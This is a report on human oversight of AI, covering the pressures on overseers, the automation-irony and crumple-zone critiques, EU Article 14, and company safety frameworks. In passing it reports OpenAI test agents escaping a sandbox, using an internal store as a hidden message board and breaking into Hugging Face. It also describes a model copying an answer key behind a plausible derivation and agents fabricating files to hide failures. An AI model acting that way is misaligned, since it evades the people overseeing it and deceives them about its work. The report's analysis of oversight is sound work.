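# Human fallibility under pressure in AI oversight and safety governance

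## Who oversees AI systems and what pressures they face

AI companies rely on many safeguards that fail if the person responsible for them fails. People read test results, answer alarms and decide whether a model goes on sale. Once it is in use, other people approve or refuse its proposed actions. An overseer is anyone whose job includes checking an AI system or a decision about one. This includes both a programmer who clicks "allow" before an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email) deletes a file and a director of the company that built the agent.

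Laws and company policies call for "human oversight" of AI, but there is little agreement on what it means. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the words "oversight" and "control". They found that many treat the two as synonyms, and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and is applied before or while a system runs, to prevent failure. Examples include a sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment, and a person whose approval the system needs before it can act. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of management and policy. It is used to find failures, repair them, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. An audit of past decisions is an example.

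Oversight and control sometimes overlap. Manheim and Homewood count attacking a model to find its flaws before release as oversight, even though it happens beforehand, and they point out that finding a flaw prevents nothing until somebody applies a control. An overseer may therefore do either job. The programmer who clicks "allow" exercises control, while a director mostly exercises oversight. Both must understand the system well enough to detect a failure, and anyone who has to step in must also be fast enough. If the designers never meant the person's judgement to affect the outcome, Manheim and Homewood see only a "veneer of human oversight" on an automated process.

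### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Overseers inside the large AI companies work under a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined such levels in its original 2023 policy, matched each with required protections, and committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since softened that commitment. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model rated High stays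 unreleased until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features that company frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and arrangements for accountability.

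Safety frameworks specify when people must decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and what they must consider, but leave much of the decision to their judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026 and written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a new level. The finding itself then rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its policy, concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

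### The overseers, from training to use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Different people oversee the model at each stage, and what they can see and stop varies widely.

During training and testing, the on-call responder is the employee on duty who must judge an alarm and decide what to do. Responders see alerts and computer logs, often without knowing much about the experiment's purpose. Their stop authority, the recognised power to halt a test, a training run or a release, has recently grown at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a new arrangement in which automated monitors examine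 models' written reasoning and actions, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff paged may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, reported that OpenAI can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. A person must give that order unless monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, in which case the work stops automatically.

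Evaluators measure what a model can do. They run some tests with safeguards switched off, so they see its abilities more directly than most colleagues do. But a test only records what the model managed on that occasion, and OpenAI treats a single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Evaluators usually cannot stop a release. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose, and other people decide how to act on it. An evaluator's place in the organisation can also become uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

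Safety advisers turn test results into a recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group, made up of leaders from across the company, then judges how much risk remains and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It sees summaries of the evidence and cannot block a deployment by itself, because OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject its recommendations. Anthropic gives more power to its nearest equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model.

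The executive who approves a release has the broadest power to halt work and the most reasons to hesitate, because they also answer for revenue, staff and competition. Executives do sometimes halt work, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes the journalist Alex Heath's account of an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (behaviour at odds with what their developers intended). OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run.

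OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Someone would then have to approve training at a point where older frameworks, which were built around release, often had no approver. OpenAI calls the fullest form of this documentation an aspiration.

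Directors rely on executives for information and often receive it late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before sharing it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees safety decisions. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across the company.

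Outside assessors are people or organisations, not employed by the developer, that examine its models, reports or incidents. They can see only what the developer lets them see, and their main power is to publish. Anthropic requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers models above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer then receives a nearly complete copy and has 30 days to comment, so its comments will normally arrive after the executives have decided. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek the views of outside experts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) engaged METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings and the terms of the engagement.

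The user is the last person to oversee an AI system and may have no training in doing so. A user sees a request on a screen and can refuse that one action. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's automated checks can halt a conversation but can also miss problems. It advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, which leaves the final check to the person who knows least about how the model behaved in testing.

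### Three ways an overseer fails

An overseer may fail to notice a problem. Suppose an evaluator has forty transcripts to read before a morning meeting. In the thirty-first, the model finds the answer key, copies the answer and writes a plausible derivation. The evaluator checks the derivation, finds it sound and records a success. Effort alone does not prevent such mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes experiments in which nursing students and nurses assessed hospital patients with the help of an AI tool and did not reliably recognise when its predictions were wrong. The researchers did not attribute this to laziness. One form of failing to notice is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

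An overseer may also recognise a problem and then be persuaded that it isn't one. Suppose a safety adviser concludes from test results that a model has crossed a threshold. At a meeting, three colleagues say the test was too easy. None of them offers data, but by the end the adviser agrees and recommends release. An AI system could also do the persuading, by fluently explaining why a worrying action is harmless. An adviser who hears a good argument should change their mind. It is a failure when the judgement changes but the evidence has not, though an outside observer may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

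The remaining failure is noticing a problem but not acting on it. For example, a responder might see at two in the morning that a model under test is trying passwords on a server it has no reason to access. She is fairly sure the run should stop. But the team spent a week setting it up, the team leader is asleep, and she might be wrong, so she lets it continue and writes a note for the day shift.

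In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether people missed a danger or were reluctant to act on it. On June 27, 2026, eleven days before the agents at OpenAI got back onto the internet and started towards Hugging Face, an alarm led responders to a test in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They had noticed something, but we can't tell from their advice alone whether they underrated the danger or were reluctant to interrupt the work. OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the message board. Some people in an organisation can therefore notice a problem while others miss it. The distinction matters in practice because a clearer alarm helps somebody who would otherwise miss the problem,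 but does little for somebody who has seen it and is afraid to act.

### Four pressures

Time pressure is the easiest pressure to document. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Since then the pace has picked up. OpenAI's governance framework allows it to skip a six-monthly update to a model's safety report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The rules also change often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so an overseer there could start an assessment under one version and finish it under another.

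The volume of work is a separate burden, since a person with plenty of time for one alert may have none for the five-hundredth. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a secondhand account on an AI news site, reports that OpenAI's monitor had flagged about 1,000 conversations for human review by early 2026. Many came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level of severity. A reviewer who sees such cases learns that alerts usually don't indicate a real problem. Users face the same problem in approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests for permission.

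Commercial pressure falls most heavily on executives, but it affects everyone below them too. Safety measures use resources that a company could sell or put into its next model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Products also follow each other quickly, which made the two-week pause in Astra's training a real expense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page listed a new cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber.

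Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Investors can add to the commercial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI's dangers, although another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

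Rank and group opinion can sway a judgement even when there is plenty of time and no money at stake. Safety advisers make recommendations to the leaders of the company that employs them. An on-call responder may have to interrupt a senior researcher's experiment, and a director may be the only one on the board to object. Anthropic's rules for reporting breaches of its policy make some allowance for these pressures. Staff may report anonymously, and they may go to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about that officer must also go to a board member.

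## Whether a person can be the last safeguard

All four pressures matter most when nobody else is left to catch a mistake. A user who approves an agent's action is often in that position, and so is an on-call responder at two in the morning. Researchers disagree about whether a system's safety should ever depend on such a person. Sceptics say it should not, because human vigilance is too weak for the job. Others blame bad design and argue that overseers could be reliable if companies and regulators gave them the power, information, rest and motives the work requires.

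### The case against relying on vigilance

The sceptical argument is older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) developed it from research on industrial plants and aircraft with automatic controls. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think the human operator is unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so they leave the operator with the rest. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

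Operators need practice to stay skilled enough to take over from a machine, and automation removes that practice. Even an experienced operator may lose the skill after a period of only watching the machine. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

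An operator who takes over must also know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants manually might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a sense of this. Someone who must act at once has to decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then someone must notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

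Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the machine.

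Bainbridge still saw a role for operators, but her recommendations depended on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to shut down. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. If it fails within seconds, the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot supply a reliable automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge also wanted operators to practise, either by taking the controls for part of each shift or by using a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

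By this reasoning, an AI company has an advantage over an airline because it can usually stop a test without the kind of danger that comes with switching off an aircraft's engines in flight. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its responders depends on that advantage, although an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes.

Bainbridge wrote for engineers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a related case to lawmakers. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm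 produces a particular prediction or decision, which Manheim and Homewood would call control.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that the evidence does not support them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee rubber-stamp each one. Giving the employee real discretion does not reliably help either, because people tend to accept bad advice from algorithms and overrule good advice.

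The other flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, provided they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it can, the court was relying on judges to correct the score's errors, with little evidence that they do.

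Green would place the burden of proof on the institution and assume that human oversight does not work until the institution shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and some uses would be prohibited. If the plan relied on human overseers, the agency would need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm effectively, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's approval.

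Promises of oversight also affect who gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green holds him and the vendors mainly responsible for putting it into use. The investigators were in what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for a failure that they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

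One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, part of the reactor core melted, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it, wrongly, from another tank that stayed full. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

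In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall (a loss of lift). Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

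In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to classify her correctly, and the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been watching a television show. Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin considers the driver's distraction a predictable result of asking someone to watch a system that usually works.

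People do not always blame the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the software. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases are evidence about how people assign blame, and do not show that automating the cockpit was a mistake.

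An approval prompt could put the user of an AI agent in a moral crumple zone. It creates a record that the user agreed to the action, even if they had no practical way to understand it.

### Designing the job around the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has said what would make it effective. They see its main purpose as reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

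The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button provides this only if it works and there is time to press it. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means understanding enough, though not everything, to recognise a risk and choose a response. They need self-control, which is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. People can lose it through lack of sleep, or in a job so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it. The overseer also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

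Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility. This helps explain why a moral crumple zone is unfair, since people blame an operator who lacked at least one of these conditions. Overseers seem to sense when such conditions are lacking. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

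Sterz and colleagues also list factors that weaken each condition. The list includes time pressure, as well as entries that correspond to heavy workloads and commercial pressure. It doesn't include rank, but two of their observations apply to rank: seeing someone else's answer first can bias a person's judgement, and an overseer whose actions are routinely ignored has no real power.

| Pressure | How it affects the overseer | Conditions it weakens |
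|---|---|---|
| Time | There are only seconds to understand a warning, or the chance to intervene passes | Epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power |
| Volume of work | The overseer becomes exhausted, or stops checking after a long run of correct outputs | Epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions |
| Commercial interest | The same person has to deliver a product and look for reasons to delay it | Fitting intentions |
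| Rank and group opinion | The overseer hears a senior colleague's verdict first, or expects others to ignore an objection | Epistemic access and causal power |

The conditions are more useful for explaining why people miss a danger than why they fail to act on one. The responder in the earlier example sees a model trying passwords on a server but lets the test continue. She can stop it, she has noticed the problem, she is awake, and she wants to prevent harm. If she fails one of the four conditions, it must be fitting intentions, because she gives too much weight to her colleagues' week of work. But Sterz and colleagues don't say how much weight that work should get when the danger is probable but unproven, which is the judgement she finds hard.

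### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, emphasizes risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, and in that sense the law makes a person the last safeguard.

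Article 14 lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

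Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues find that these rules cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well, and self-control to some extent. The rules barely address fitting intentions, because the law regulates actions and largely ignores motives. The Act's heavy penalties give companies a reason to comply, but Article 14 does little about commercial pressure, which mainly affects intentions. Article 14 also relies on awareness of automation bias to counter it, although Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

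None of these duties applies yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish detailed guidance on how to comply. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendments also remove AI in machinery from the full high-risk regime and require the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

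Those standards matter because Article 14 does not define effective oversight. Johann Laux, who researches the subject at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on its podcast in February 2026 that a company could hand an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and treat the requirement as met. To know whether the instructions worked, someone would have to test how the overseer behaved afterwards, which is slow and expensive. Green wants agencies to supply that kind of evidence, but none of the 41 policies he surveyed required it before a system went into use.

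Even after it takes effect, Article 14 will cover high-risk systems only while they are in use, so it will not provide protection or instructions for a responder watching a model in training.

### How overseeing agents may weaken the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, the target of July's break-in.

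A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests for permission to continue lead to approval fatigue. The user also gets less practice at the task, and so becomes worse at spotting when the agent has done it badly. A beginner who relies on an agent may never acquire the skill needed to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

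Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could make the next model harder to oversee. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a success. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer trains on that approval, the model learns to produce more such summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely, even if nobody intends this. They present this loop as a possibility and support it with related findings, such as evidence that users prefer models that flatter them.

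Their proposals are for both developers of agents and organisations that use them. A developer could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or ask them at a critical moment what evidence would change their mind. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that the user makes one considered decision instead of many quick ones. Software could check anything that needs no judgement.

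An employer could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also drop output targets that penalize careful checking, and make sure reviewers do not benefit from approving what they review. Some proposals involve monitoring the overseer, such as by planting known errors in an agent's output and arranging rest or retraining for anyone who misses them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures of good oversight can stop being reliable once people try to satisfy them.

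Interest in the work matters as well. Bainbridge described monitoring as "very boring but very responsible", and knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer role, more insight into the AI's weaknesses, a meaningful contribution to make and colleagues to consult. The workshops are evidence of what overseers find discouraging, but they don't show how many more errors people would catch in a better-designed job.

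### Testing each view against the other

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used an algorithm that scores the risk to children, and were able to override many of its errors. Green treats the case as an exception to a discouraging pattern, while Sterz and colleagues count it as a sign that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The case shows that useful oversight is possible in some settings, but a regulator cannot learn from it which other settings are similar. This uncertainty supports Green's demand for evidence before each system goes into use more than it supports general pessimism about overseers.

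Green's claim that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own isn't true of every kind of work, which weakens the argument about the impossible task. A completed sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to solve. A responder can see that a model should not be guessing passwords without understanding the entire cyberattack, and Sterz and colleagues require only that a person know enough to recognise a risk and respond. The sceptics' argument does hold for other tasks. An evaluator who reads a sound derivation cannot tell from it that the model copied the answer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures from the people they worked for, for instance by fabricating files. A person may therefore be a reasonable safeguard against conspicuous misbehaviour but a poor one against subtle errors or deception.

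Remedies can also make matters worse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures, design and automation, the standard tools of the field that studies how people work with machines. Each can increase the problem it was meant to reduce. Bainbridge wondered whether a display so clear that operators need not think about it would leave them knowing less about the plant. She also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors could undermine trust in the same way, although an employer might avoid this by telling staff about the practice and identifying each planted error afterwards. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report every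 time they overrule the system, they may overrule it less often than they should.

If safety does not rest on the person at the screen, as the sceptics argue, it must rest on something else, but the alternatives also depend on people. Automatic alarms need someone to notice when they fail. Green's institutional process relies on agency heads, experts and elected representatives, who are overseers too. They have more time than a responder and can reject a whole system, but they depend on other people's summaries and may have political or commercial reasons to approve it. Green's requirement for outside approval deals with only part of that problem.

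Checks made in advance also work best for a tool with one fixed purpose, such as scoring defendants. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions as it works. Green might answer that an agency should not use such a system for important decisions. But AI companies are already selling these systems and asking customers to approve what the agents do.

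Better design helps only if someone is willing to pay for it. Breaks, rotation and practice without AI all reduce output, which many organisations buy agents to increase. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. An employer under commercial pressure may therefore keep the approval button but drop the measures that would make it useful, creating the false reassurance Green warns about.

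Htin proposes using negligence law to hold someone liable. Under a common American test, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to verify an AI's detection of a tumour from patterns that no human can see. No amount of effort would let the doctor do this, so B is effectively infinite and a court applying the test could not fairly find the doctor negligent. The developer may be able to make the system easier to check with a much smaller burden. Htin would therefore presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk management standard. An organisation that put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job for human abilities would also be negligent. The system would still have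 a human overseer, but much of the blame would move to the organisations that shape the overseer's job.

### The factual questions

Neither side thinks that adding a person to an existing system is enough to make it safe. They disagree about how much a well-supported overseer can contribute, and several of the disputed points are questions of fact.

One open question is how many errors people miss when they are hurried or overloaded, and how many of those they would catch with rest, smaller workloads or a chance to form their own view first. If these measures would help people catch most of the missed errors, Article 14 could work once good standards exist. If they would help catch only a few, it is safer to base policy on Green's approach, which assumes that oversight doesn't work until someone proves that it does.

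It is also uncertain how quickly overseeing an AI system reduces a person's ability to oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and early studies. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and compare those who regularly practise without AI with those who do not. The answer may vary with the kind of work, because it depends partly on whether checking an AI's output stays easier than producing it as models improve.

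Better information will not help if people recognise a danger and still let the work continue, or if a confident colleague or a model's fluent answers can persuade them they were wrong. Designers would then have to change what happens when an overseer hesitates. Green's institutional alternative similarly works only if the people who run the institutions enforce a burden of proof even when doing so delays something they want.

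## Whether companies should bind themselves, keep discretion or be bound by law

A company may adopt a safety rule when it is easy to follow, then find a year later that following it means cancelling a launch. By then the people who apply the rule are short of time, and investors and colleagues want them to approve the launch. Writers on AI governance disagree about what would make them keep to the rule. Some want the company to commit itself in advance, leaving as little as possible to decide under pressure. Others doubt that anyone can write good rules that early, and would let executives use their judgement as long as they explain it in public. Still others expect competition to undermine both approaches, and favour law or an agreement among rival companies.

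### Deciding in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. When he begs for release, they tighten the ropes, as he ordered beforehand. He could not rely on willpower because he expected the song to change his mind about what to do.

A pre-commitment is a rule, adopted in advance, that fixes what an organisation will do if a stated condition arises. An AI company might promise that, until particular safeguards work, it will not release a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. When such a model appears, a rival may be about to launch, and the staff who built the model will have arguments for releasing it. Some of those arguments may be good, but people tend to judge an argument badly when they stand to gain from it, so supporters of pre-commitment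 want them to decide earlier, when they have less to gain.

Ulysses also had ropes and a crew that could not hear him, and a company needs something to do the same work. Its promise needs a clear trigger, so that people inside and outside the company would agree on whether the condition had arisen. It needs an outside enforcer who does not share the temptation. And breaking the promise has to cost more than keeping it. A company that considers only its own interests will keep its promise if

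p × C > G

where G is what the company gains by going ahead, C is the penalty for breaking the promise, including lost trust, and p is the chance that somebody establishes the breach and makes the company pay.

Suppose keeping a promise to delay would cost a company $2 billion, and a proven breach would cost it $5 billion in fines, lost customers and departing staff. If outsiders would certainly be able to prove a breach, the company waits. If the trigger is so vague that they could prove a breach only one time in four, the expected penalty falls to $1.25 billion and the company goes ahead. The cost of delay also grows with the business, so a company may keep a promise while it is small and break it once it is large, even if the wording and the people stay the same.

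Ulysses could choose the right precaution because the goddess Circe had told him what the Sirens would do. Nobody can tell a company writing rules for models three years away what those models will do. If the company gets a rule wrong, a binding promise will make it do the wrong thing, but if it allows an exception for mistakes, anyone who wants to escape the promise for other reasons can use that exception too.

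### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how these problems arise in practice. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote the first version in September 2023, its models could do little more than chat, and it wanted rules for dangers that did not yet exist. The policy grouped the safeguards required at each capability threshold into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI explains that the promise to pause followed from Anthropic's public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

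Anthropic hoped the promise would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. It also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It already expected some later safeguards to be too demanding for one company, and counted on governments to be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

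The promise changed what Anthropic built. ASL-3 is the level meant mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have now done so.

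As a binding promise, though, the policy had gaps. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels, which would cover the most dangerous models, largely undefined. No outside body could enforce the policy. It also contained an exception, which GovAI traces through the early versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. If a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, though it would then have to put serious effort into urging the US government to regulate.

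Other amendments left more to the judgement of Anthropic's staff, according to the policy's changelog. In October 2024 the company replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, because the science of testing could not support one. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. Other changes extended the policy, adding thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and AI that helps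 state weapons programmes.

### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause whenever it could not make a model safe enough. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to maintain its ASL-3 protections. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model, which the old policy required at a later stage.

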